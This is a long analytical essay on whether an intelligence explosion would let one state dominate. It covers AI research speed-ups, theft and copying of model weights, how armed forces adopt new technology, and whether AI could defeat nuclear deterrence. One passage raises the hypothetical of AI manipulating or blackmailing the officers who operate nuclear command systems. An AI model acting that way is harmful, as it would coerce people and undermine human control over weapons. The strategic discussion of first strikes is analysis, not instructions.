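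Outsiders have less evidence. In early 2026, METR surveyed technical workers, who estimated their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. But people are bad at judging this. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites this kind of difficulty as a reason for caution about staff surveys. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it.

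The best outside estimate is still METR's factor of about 1.7, which relies on evidence from Anthropic and agrees reasonably well with the company's August estimate of "not yet twice as fast". The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is not fully independent either, because its most important input is the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey.

### Chips, experiments and slow steps

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its products. If ideas are plentiful and chips are scarce, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Nobody knows how far cleverer researchers could make up for fewer experiments. One study tried to estimate this from how companies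 responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but its results were inconclusive.

Steps that AI cannot speed up have a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. The total falls by almost half, and it can't fall much further until somebody improves the other process. Anthropic has already met a problem like this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the people who review it became the company's bottleneck.

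There is also evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a developer whose computing power stops growing eventually stops improving, however good its algorithms are. They note that the pattern could partly reflect what researchers have chosen to work on, since companies that expect more chips every year have little reason to look for methods that don't need them.

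These limits lower the product in the formula, so a runaway becomes less likely, but they don't necessarily help the follower. If chips are the bottleneck, the side with more of them gains more from the same AI, and a company whose AI earns more money can buy more chips.

### Could the pace rise without limit?

In the simplest equations, an r above 1 sends capability to infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but on a curve of this shape any lead becomes overwhelming as the date approaches. Suppose capability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before that date, and a rival follows the same curve four months later. The leader is ahead by a factor of 5 a month before its date, about 18 a week before, and over 120 a day before.

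In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that curves in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time are much harder to get than the equations suggest. The equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability cannot reach infinity. It can do so only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so capability remains finite at every date.

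Generation times are unlikely to shrink like that. Designing better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a much faster steady pace, and then level off near some ceiling.

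An intelligence explosion could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, and that faster self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also shows that measurements over a limited stretch of the curve cannot prove or rule out runaway growth, because faster growth in one range can make up for growth that is too slow in another. A product of 0.56 today is therefore only weak evidence about next year.

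The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even the fast phases would last long. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues list among what might be the strongest arguments on that side, argues that it is extraordinary to claim that intelligence would undergo sustained, accelerating growth, and that defenders of this claim have offered little evidence for it. Thorstad argues that growth would slow because good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and physical resources run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess.

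The chess example is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithms, as Ord explains. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same record counts as linear or exponential depending on the scale. The models already include bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both are real, and the dispute is about how large they are. Thorstad's complaint about evidence still holds, since the most careful calibration so far depends on a survey of one company's staff. But he is arguing against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a government worried about its rival has reason to care about much smaller gains.

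### A four-month lead, worked through

Ord's phases can be used to calculate how a lead changes. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so its AI is twice as capable as its rival's. The leader then crosses a threshold at which AI takes over most of the research, and its pace triples to three doublings every four months. The rival continues at the old pace until it reaches the same threshold four months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled three times, making its AI eight times as capable as the rival's. Both then improve at the faster pace, so the ratio stays at eight.

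The rival is still four months behind. If both sides follow the same curve, the gap in time stays the same, and only the amount of progress made within it changes. The gap in time widens only if the leader has something that the rival lacks at the same stage, such as more chips. The claim that any gap can only grow therefore depends on progress that never stops accelerating, or on an advantage other than being first.

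The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. METR's factor of 1.7 would turn a twofold lead into a roughly 3.2-fold lead, while a tenfold speed-up would turn it into a 1,024-fold lead. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of something close to a threefold speed-up, a tripling of growth in effective compute by 2029. The median expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%.

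The importance of a factor of 8 depends on the measure. Ord gives the example of reliability, which can be measured as the average time between mistakes or as the share of answers that are right. A system that fails once in 80 tasks goes eight times as long between mistakes as one that fails once in 10, but its share of right answers is 98.75% compared with 90%. That difference might decide whether a cyber operation with many steps succeeds, but it might hardly matter in translating documents. Even where the difference matters, it might not give a state power over others.

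The factor also may not last. If both sides eventually reach the same ceiling, the rival gets there four months after the leader and the lead disappears, unless the leader has used it before then.

### Theft, copying and open release

A rival can also use other developers' work, which the argument so far has left out. It can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned in training, or learn the leader's methods from people who know them. It can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation, or download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights.

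With any of these, the gap becomes the age of whatever the rival copies instead of the original four months. The table gives the leader's advantage under the example's assumptions.

| Age of the rival's copy | Leader's advantage before the threshold | After both sides have crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 64 times |

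Fast copying strongly limits a leader's advantage. But once progress speeds up, a copy goes out of date three times as quickly, so a rival would have to cut its copying delay from four months to about 40 days to stay within a factor of 2 of the leader.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months. Followers can also catch up using less computing power. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, against 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

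The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. After the threshold, increasing the lag from four months to eight would widen the gap from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64.

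The pitch deck's prediction has not come true so far. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424, a gap at which voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. However, the prediction was about later cycles, so it could still prove right. The leaderboard's gap between closed and open models has also widened, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%.

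These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. During an intelligence explosion, a company would have good reason to keep its best systems to itself, since they would be worth more for doing research than as products. Companies that now publish their weights might stop, and rivals could not distil models they had no access to, which would leave espionage as the only way to copy them.

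A successful theft would erase the leader's advantage overnight, but the thief would still have to run the model on its own chips. Suppose it has fewer chips than the leader and manages two doublings every four months while the leader manages three. The leader would then be ahead by a factor of 2 after four months, 4 after eight and 8 after a year. In this example, one theft gains the rival a year, and to stay level for longer it would have to steal again or find more chips.

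## Would superior machine intelligence make a state dominant?

If a state keeps its lead, it will have better thinking available than its rivals, but it must still turn that thinking into weapons, wealth or influence over what others do. Those who believe it would become dominant expect this to happen quickly. Their opponents think most of the difficulty lies in this step, and a good deal of history supports them.

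### The Gulf War, speeded up

Aschenbrenner makes the most detailed case for dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He estimates that the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

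He describes four main routes from AI to military power. Superhuman hacking could cripple much of an adversary's forces. Automated research could produce new weapons and defences against them. Drone swarms and robot armies could do the fighting. Once robots can do physical work, factories could multiply, the economy could grow by tens of percent a year, and the leading state could build millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Military journals have published similar arguments. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the "Free World" win the race to AGI.

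Aschenbrenner's numbers are consistent if the lead is long enough. If a century of progress takes a decade, a lead of two to three years amounts to 20 to 30 years of progress, which matches the technological gap in the Gulf War. But a lead of four months amounts to only a little over three years, and armed forces often fight with equipment much older than that. For short leads, Aschenbrenner relies on a rapid intelligence explosion, after which the leader's AI could win by hacking, or with a limited number of drones, before it had changed much else.

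The Gulf War is also a weaker precedent than it looks. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses, because US Marines in much older tanks also suffered very few. Many Iraqi units had piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and gave them little protection. Biddle concluded that advanced weapons are very effective against an enemy who makes mistakes but much less so against one who makes few.

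The industrial route to dominance is slower than the growth rates suggest, and it works only if the rival is shut out of the technology for many years. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the leader's grows by 30% a year while the rival's grows by 3%. After ten years the leader's economy is about ten times as large. But if the rival gets the same technology after two years and then grows just as fast, the ratio stays at about 1.6 (1.3² / 1.03²). The American economy was roughly that much larger than China's in 2025 at market exchange rates, and this did not let the United States dictate to China.

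### From anarchy to hierarchy

According to the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, a state would try to dominate if it could because the strongest state is the safest. Great powers have no authority above them and cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they seek as much power as they can get. In his 2026 article *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, as summarised by India's World under the same title, Mearsheimer maintains that the search for security is a competition that "never goes away".

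Tinnirello applied this theory to advanced AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019). Rendall and colleagues cite him for the claim that a state with a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy. That state would stand above the others, somewhat as a government stands above its citizens, and competition between states would end.

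In his 2001 book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, Mearsheimer argued that world domination was practically impossible, mainly because it is so hard to project power across oceans, but he made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority. By his reasoning, superintelligence could be another exception if it removed that difficulty. However, his theory only explains why states would want to develop superintelligence first. Whether any of them could use it to dominate the rest depends on whether claims about the technology, such as Aschenbrenner's, are true.

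The LessWrong review *Book Review AI Safety and Security* objects that Tinnirello's chapter could apply to any highly destructive weapon. The comparison raises a problem for the hierarchy claim, because the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Defenders of the claim can reply that the United States had few bombs at first and was unwilling to use them for conquest, and that a superintelligence would be useful for far more than destroying cities.

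### Why the inventor may not benefit

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether armed forces adopt a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how much they have to change to use it. A force may have to retrain its people, rewrite its doctrine and promote a different kind of officer. Such changes are hardest for old organisations that experiment little and define their job narrowly.

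In Horowitz's theory, who gains from an innovation and for how long depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts existing routines. A cheap innovation that fits those routines spreads fast, so no one keeps an advantage for long. An expensive one that is easy to absorb favors rich, established powers, while a cheap but disruptive one can let newer, more flexible forces overtake them. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few can adopt it, and those who do may stay ahead for decades. Horowitz therefore accepts that military superiority can last, but he expects it to go to the force that adapts best, even if another has better technology. Carayannis and Draper (2023) cite a 2018 article of his for the more extreme idea that a single state with AGI could lock in its supremacy by preventing any rival from developing its own.

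In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, make a country richer only as they spread to ordinary firms, which can take decades. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits. According to Ding, the country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology, even if another country has better laboratories. In the 1980s, for example, Japan took the lead in important parts of electronics and seemed to many Americans about to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

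The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this reasoning to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of products, and changes in how people and institutions work as separate stages. They expect the last stage to take decades and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people can give to a machine or withhold from it. They see little room for superhuman performance in some tasks. For example, they doubt that AI will predict geopolitical events much better than skilled human teams, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

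These views predict different winners and timescales.

| View | Who gains most | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The state with the best AI | Months to a few years |
| Horowitz | The armed force that can afford the change and reorganises around it | Once doctrine, training and careers have changed |
| Ding | The economy in which AI spreads most widely | Decades |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No single winner, with gains varying by sector | Decades, and longest where errors are dangerous |

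Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Ding's theory is about slow shifts in economic rank, so it explains little about a cyberattack that succeeds within hours. Horowitz's theory is the most relevant to war.

### Britain invents the aircraft carrier

The aircraft carrier is a good test because Britain had a clear lead. In 1918 it completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, about four years before the United States and Japan had their first carriers. The British also had ideas about how to use carriers, and in 1917 Admiral David Beatty had proposed attacking the German fleet in harbour with about 120 torpedo aircraft.

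Britain put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, and the Navy did not fully regain control of them until 1939. For most of those years the Navy treated carriers mainly as support for its battleships. American officers tried out larger air attacks in exercises. A 1926 law also required the captains of US carriers to be aviators, which made flying a path to high command. Japan learned a lot from a British training mission in the early 1920s and later put its large carriers into a single striking force. When six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, Britain had no comparable force.

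The first part of this story supports Horowitz, because the best technology was not enough to keep Britain ahead. Britain had the best carrier technology for a few years but lost its lead because it organised badly, and it did not have the strongest carrier force in 1941.

The rest of this history is more favorable to Aschenbrenner, who claims that production can decide a war. Japan adapted well but could not replace the four carriers it lost at Midway in 1942 as fast as the United States could build new ones. By the end of the war, the US Navy had about a hundred carriers of all sizes, and no other navy has had nearly as many since. This also fits Horowitz's prediction for an innovation that is both expensive and disruptive. But naval superiority did not give the United States control over other great powers.

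The test favours Horowitz, who used carriers as one of the cases in his book. A more serious limitation is that a superintelligent adviser, unlike a carrier, might redesign the training, doctrine and procurement that hold back its own adoption. This is probably the best reply that believers in dominance have, and Horowitz's historical cases cannot rule it out. Still, Britain already had people with good ideas about carriers but lacked an organisation willing to give them the aircraft and the authority, and better advice might not have changed that.

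### Armed forces and AI in 2025 and 2026

The US armed forces are now going through a similar process. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that America's lead of a few months over open Chinese models means almost nothing militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. If one country gets a model four months before its rival but takes three years to put it into service, and the rival takes only two years, the rival will have it in service eight months earlier.

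In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh the risks of moving imperfectly. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy. Most military AI works only when connected to the internet, and an enemy would quickly try to cut that connection. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons, sensors or field equipment. In March the Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that works when communications are poor or jammed, but it is still at an early stage.

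American forces already use AI for intelligence and planning. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that using AI on the front line is harder, and that the United States is still learning from Ukraine's use of it in autonomous drones. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, said the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that people trust in operations. To do that, the Pentagon needs clean data, clear lines of authority and connections to old systems that were not designed for AI.

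Adoption in the wider economy is uneven too. The United States ranks 24th in the world at 28%, far behind Singapore at 61% and the United Arab Emirates at 54%, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted in The Cipher Brief. These figures should worry anyone who finds Ding convincing, but they also show that high adoption is not enough to make a state dominant, since neither country is close to being a superpower.

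This evidence all concerns AI well short of superintelligence, and part of it comes from interviews with people who work for security companies. It supports Horowitz's view of the present but doesn't show what more capable systems would do.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, accepts much of the forecast and still thinks adoption matters most. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview, he compares AI to the coming of the market economy, which transformed Europe over two centuries, and says changes on that scale may now take less than a decade. But he is sceptical about AGI as a single event because AI is "spiky", with progress fast on some tasks and slow on others. He thinks the Pentagon already knows about AI and needs to act, but uses the prospect of AGI partly as an excuse to put off changes it could make now.

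### Is thinking the bottleneck?

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a century of progress in a decade assumes that better thinking speeds up nearly everything else. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, four for research and design and six for building, testing and training crews. If AI does the research and design ten times as fast, the programme takes 6.4 years, or about 1.6 times as fast. For the whole programme to go ten times as fast, building, testing and training would have to speed up tenfold too.

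AI could also eliminate some of those years by replacing physical tests with simulations or designing weapons that are easier to build. Robots could build them, if robotics progresses as Aschenbrenner assumes. He acknowledges that "many frictions" could slow this process, but replies that the leading state would not need "godlike" advances to win. That is true if its rivals don't improve their forces, but they will, using AI that is only somewhat worse.

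AI also depends on infrastructure that takes time to build. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model what limits a country's AI, including chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Some of these take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips can still lack the power or cooling to use them. They also note that Iran has targeted data centres with drones. A state that relied on superintelligence would need to protect a few large data centres and their power supply from drones and other weapons far less intelligent than its AI.

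Cyber operations are the best candidate for a quick advantage, because an attacker can find a flaw, write the code and use it without a factory. The first state with a powerful AI for finding software flaws can repair its own systems before others attack them, and plant hidden access in its rivals' systems. Danzig calls this first-mover advantage "significant but perishable", since others will eventually have similar tools and make their own repairs. Until then, the leading state could win a war if it acted at once, or it could strengthen its defences and end up safer without dominating anyone.

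### Who would give the orders?

A government contains people with different aims. Offensive realism ignores this by treating each state as one person, and so does talk of what "the United States" would do with superintelligence. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts against events, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response he expected. If the whole US government believed that AI would soon decide who rules the world, it would hardly have loosened controls on the chips needed to build it. But some officials care more about exports or relations with allies, and they also help decide policy.

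Rivals also have internal divisions, which can help the stronger side. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with roughly a thousand Spaniards, but he won largely because tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies and some of their subjects joined him. Smallpox had also killed many of the defenders. A superintelligence might be very good at finding such divisions, but the state using it would then depend on allies with their own aims.

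The state might not control the AI. Companies build the most capable American systems, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard those companies can be to command. Anthropic was the first company to put such systems on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it received a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Cipher Brief reports that talks later broke down because Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, using an authority historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

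The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but that did not make the company supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Governments find it easier to stop a model than to make a company build or adapt one. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* cites a case in which Anthropic had to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos, as a sign that the US government is starting to take the security implications of powerful AI seriously. In an emergency, Washington could take over the leading companies, as Aschenbrenner has proposed, but it would need their staff to keep working. A few months of resignations and lawsuits could erase a lead of the same length.

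The Chinese state may have fewer disputes of this kind. The Cipher Brief describes a centralised system in which the government can draw civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. If so, the country with the better AI might be less able to use it. However, an army with complete authority over its suppliers can still use their products badly.

### What a dominant state could do

A measure of a country's total AI power is useful for comparing industries, but it doesn't predict whether the country will get its way in a particular dispute. The United States had overwhelming air superiority in Afghanistan for twenty years, and the Taliban still took Kabul in 2021. People who make claims about dominance tend to treat power as a single quantity, so that more AI means more power of every kind. Clancy and Naugle come close to this in their model by assuming that a country's national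 power in AI depends on its total computing power, although they also propose counting its advanced models.

People who expect AI to give a state a lasting advantage also differ on how much power it would bring. *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races* quotes Bostrom on "complete world domination" and Amodei on "robust military superiority". Amodei also wants democracies to offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. A country with robust military superiority might still have to bargain over trade or borders.

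But a state could be dominant without governing the world or winning every war. Amadori and colleagues describe a leader that uses its advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by force, and so makes its position permanent. That is much easier than occupying a large country, so the failure in Afghanistan is little evidence about whether it would work. The leader would have to find and disable its rivals' large data centres and chip factories, and do so again whenever they rebuilt. Cyberattacks and drones might be enough, provided the leader knew where these sites were and nuclear-armed rivals did not retaliate.

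## Could advanced AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The United States cannot safely invade North Korea, which has 7% of its population and a tiny fraction of its wealth, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the hardest test of the claim that AI would make one state dominant. The state with the best AI might have ten times its rival's industry and far better drones, but it cannot safely force the rival to give up anything vital as long as the rival can destroy several of its cities in return.

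In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not cancel nuclear deterrence. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The stronger and more skilful side used to tend to win conflicts between great powers. In a conflict between nuclear powers, each side puts pressure on the other by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent regards as marginal, but he doubts that it could help anyone conquer a nuclear power.

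In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he expects superintelligence to outclass nuclear deterrents. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones might slip into enemy territory to locate and sabotage the weapons. Others who worry about superintelligence are more cautious. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, calls undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar", though it suggests several superweapons that might do it.

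An attacker has three ways to prevent retaliation. It can destroy the defender's weapons before launch, shoot down the missiles afterwards, or stop the launch orders from getting through.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined all three in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They discussed the details in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. They think deterrence will probably survive, but they are less certain than Fearon.

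Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and the newest boats are very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. AI might help navies find submarines by combining faint sonar, magnetic and satellite signals that mean little separately.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed technical case that advanced AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. He proposes large constellations of satellites, some using radar to look for the wakes of moving submarines and others using lasers to detect submarines down to about 200 metres. The lasers need clear weather, and both methods give only occasional sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine after a satellite found it.

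A country whose submarines became easier to find would take countermeasures. Winter-Levy points out that a navy can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep their submarines fairly close to home, where the two countries can remove an enemy's sensors and drones. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could move missile submarines to Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior.

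Submarine tracking has succeeded temporarily before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy often tracked Soviet submarines successfully because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once, and the Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines.

AI looks more promising against mobile launchers, the large trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at searching them. An attacker doesn't need a launcher's exact position, because it can use nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher might be. On open ground, that area grows with the square of the time since the launcher was last seen, so halving the time cuts the area to a quarter and the attacker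 needs far fewer warheads.

A defender can make its mobile missile launchers harder to track by hanging nets over roads, building decoys, driving faster, or moving the launchers at night and under cloud. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help the side that is hiding, since it can also design better deceptions. He calls AI a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

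### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A good missile defence would make a first strike easier, because it could intercept a few surviving missiles. But long-range missiles are hard to intercept because they fly at about 20 times the speed of sound, take less than 30 minutes to travel between Russia or China and the United States, and can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

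Cost is the main problem with missile defence, and Pimpale thinks AI could solve it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can overwhelm the defence for much less than the defender spends. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s for whoever leads in AI, mainly by automating engineering and paperwork. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit might then be affordable.

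Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller drop in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI made both free and left everything else unchanged, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level, not to a tenth. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly. He gives some reason to expect this, noting that a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

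Even a tenfold cut would only bring his $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. In his example of AI reversing the balance, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold cut. The defence would also need more than one interceptor per missile, because most interceptors in low orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

A perfect defence against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks it is doing so partly because of concern about American missile defences. He adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. Traffickers get huge quantities of drugs past the police, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack airfields.

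### Stopping the launch orders

An attacker might disable the networks that detect attacks and carry orders, rather than the weapons themselves. In the United States, these networks consist of more than 150 systems. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. AI makes little difference there because the bunkers are hard to break open, not hard to find. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, but also the hardest to assess, because both the flaws and the defences are secret.

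Fearon proposes isolating the networks from all others far more strictly than states do now, and using strong encryption and printed tables of random codes to protect the radio links that must remain. He also notes that a cyberattack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

Some retaliation doesn't require a working command system. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response if its leaders were dead.

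But people also run these systems, and an isolated network offers no protection if AI can manipulate or blackmail the officers who operate it, or the head of state. Fearon admits he has no answer to this. He thinks such a power is fanciful, and that if it existed, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

### What are the odds of destroying everything?

Fearon argues more generally that a disarming strike has too many parts. The attacker would have to hit submarines, trucks, silos and bombers almost simultaneously, which requires thousands of steps to go right. Replacing people with machines removes some human errors but adds hardware and software that can fail. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real targets. AI could run better simulations, but they would depend on guesses about the enemy that nobody could check beforehand.

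Even without advanced AI, the defender can make the problem harder at little cost. It can deploy more decoys or choose routes by tossing a coin in a closed room. Even a superintelligence cannot predict the toss if it lacks information about the coin and how it is tossed.

To see how reliable a disarming strike must be, suppose an attacker has to destroy 400 targets, and success against one has no effect on success against another. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying a single target raised to the 400th power.

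| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.97% | 0.1 | about 90% |

For a 90% chance of complete success, the attacker's weapons could fail only about once in 3,800 attempts. Showing that reliability with 95% confidence would take about 11,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. Even one surviving submarine can be enough for retaliation. Winter-Levy says it could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a missile defence that stopped 90% of them would still let 20 through.

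Small arsenals are much easier to eliminate than large ones. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 20 targets has an 82% chance of destroying them all. Britain usually has only one missile submarine on patrol, and North Korea, which Fearon uses to show how much protection nuclear weapons give, has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia or China. His argument is strongest for large and well-hidden forces, and he limits his conclusion to states that have deployed their weapons properly.

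In a real strike, the failures would not be independent. The same AI system would probably choose all the targets, using the same satellites and the same assumptions about how the enemy hides its weapons. If the enemy found a way to blind the satellites or fool the system, hundreds of attacks could fail together.

In the extreme case, the strike destroys either everything or nothing. If each target has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all 400 is then also 99%, compared with 1.8% if the targets' fates were independent. On average four targets still survive, but only because there is a 1% chance that all 400 do. A shared cause of failure can make a perfect strike much more likely and a failed one much worse. It is also very hard to measure, because thousands of tests on single targets may never reveal a countermeasure that the enemy is saving for a war.

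These odds are for an attacker who needs to destroy every weapon. Most academic theorists think an attacker would need to, since even 10% of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the first row of the table, a leader who would accept up to four surviving weapons would have a 63% chance of success if the failures were independent. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country will accept is a political question, which better technology cannot settle.

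Pimpale thinks AI could also weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, and he estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Smaller warheads are enough only if the attacker knows exactly where each target is. If it has to bombard whole areas to hit mobile launchers, it will need many more warheads or much larger ones.

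### If AI moves faster than the countermeasures

Most of the defender's options take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology used to advance slowly enough for states to protect their weapons, and that a self-improving AI could put one country years or even centuries ahead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the pace of AI progress is the main uncertainty in their own argument. If AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, deterrence could have gaps even though each new method of attack has a countermeasure.

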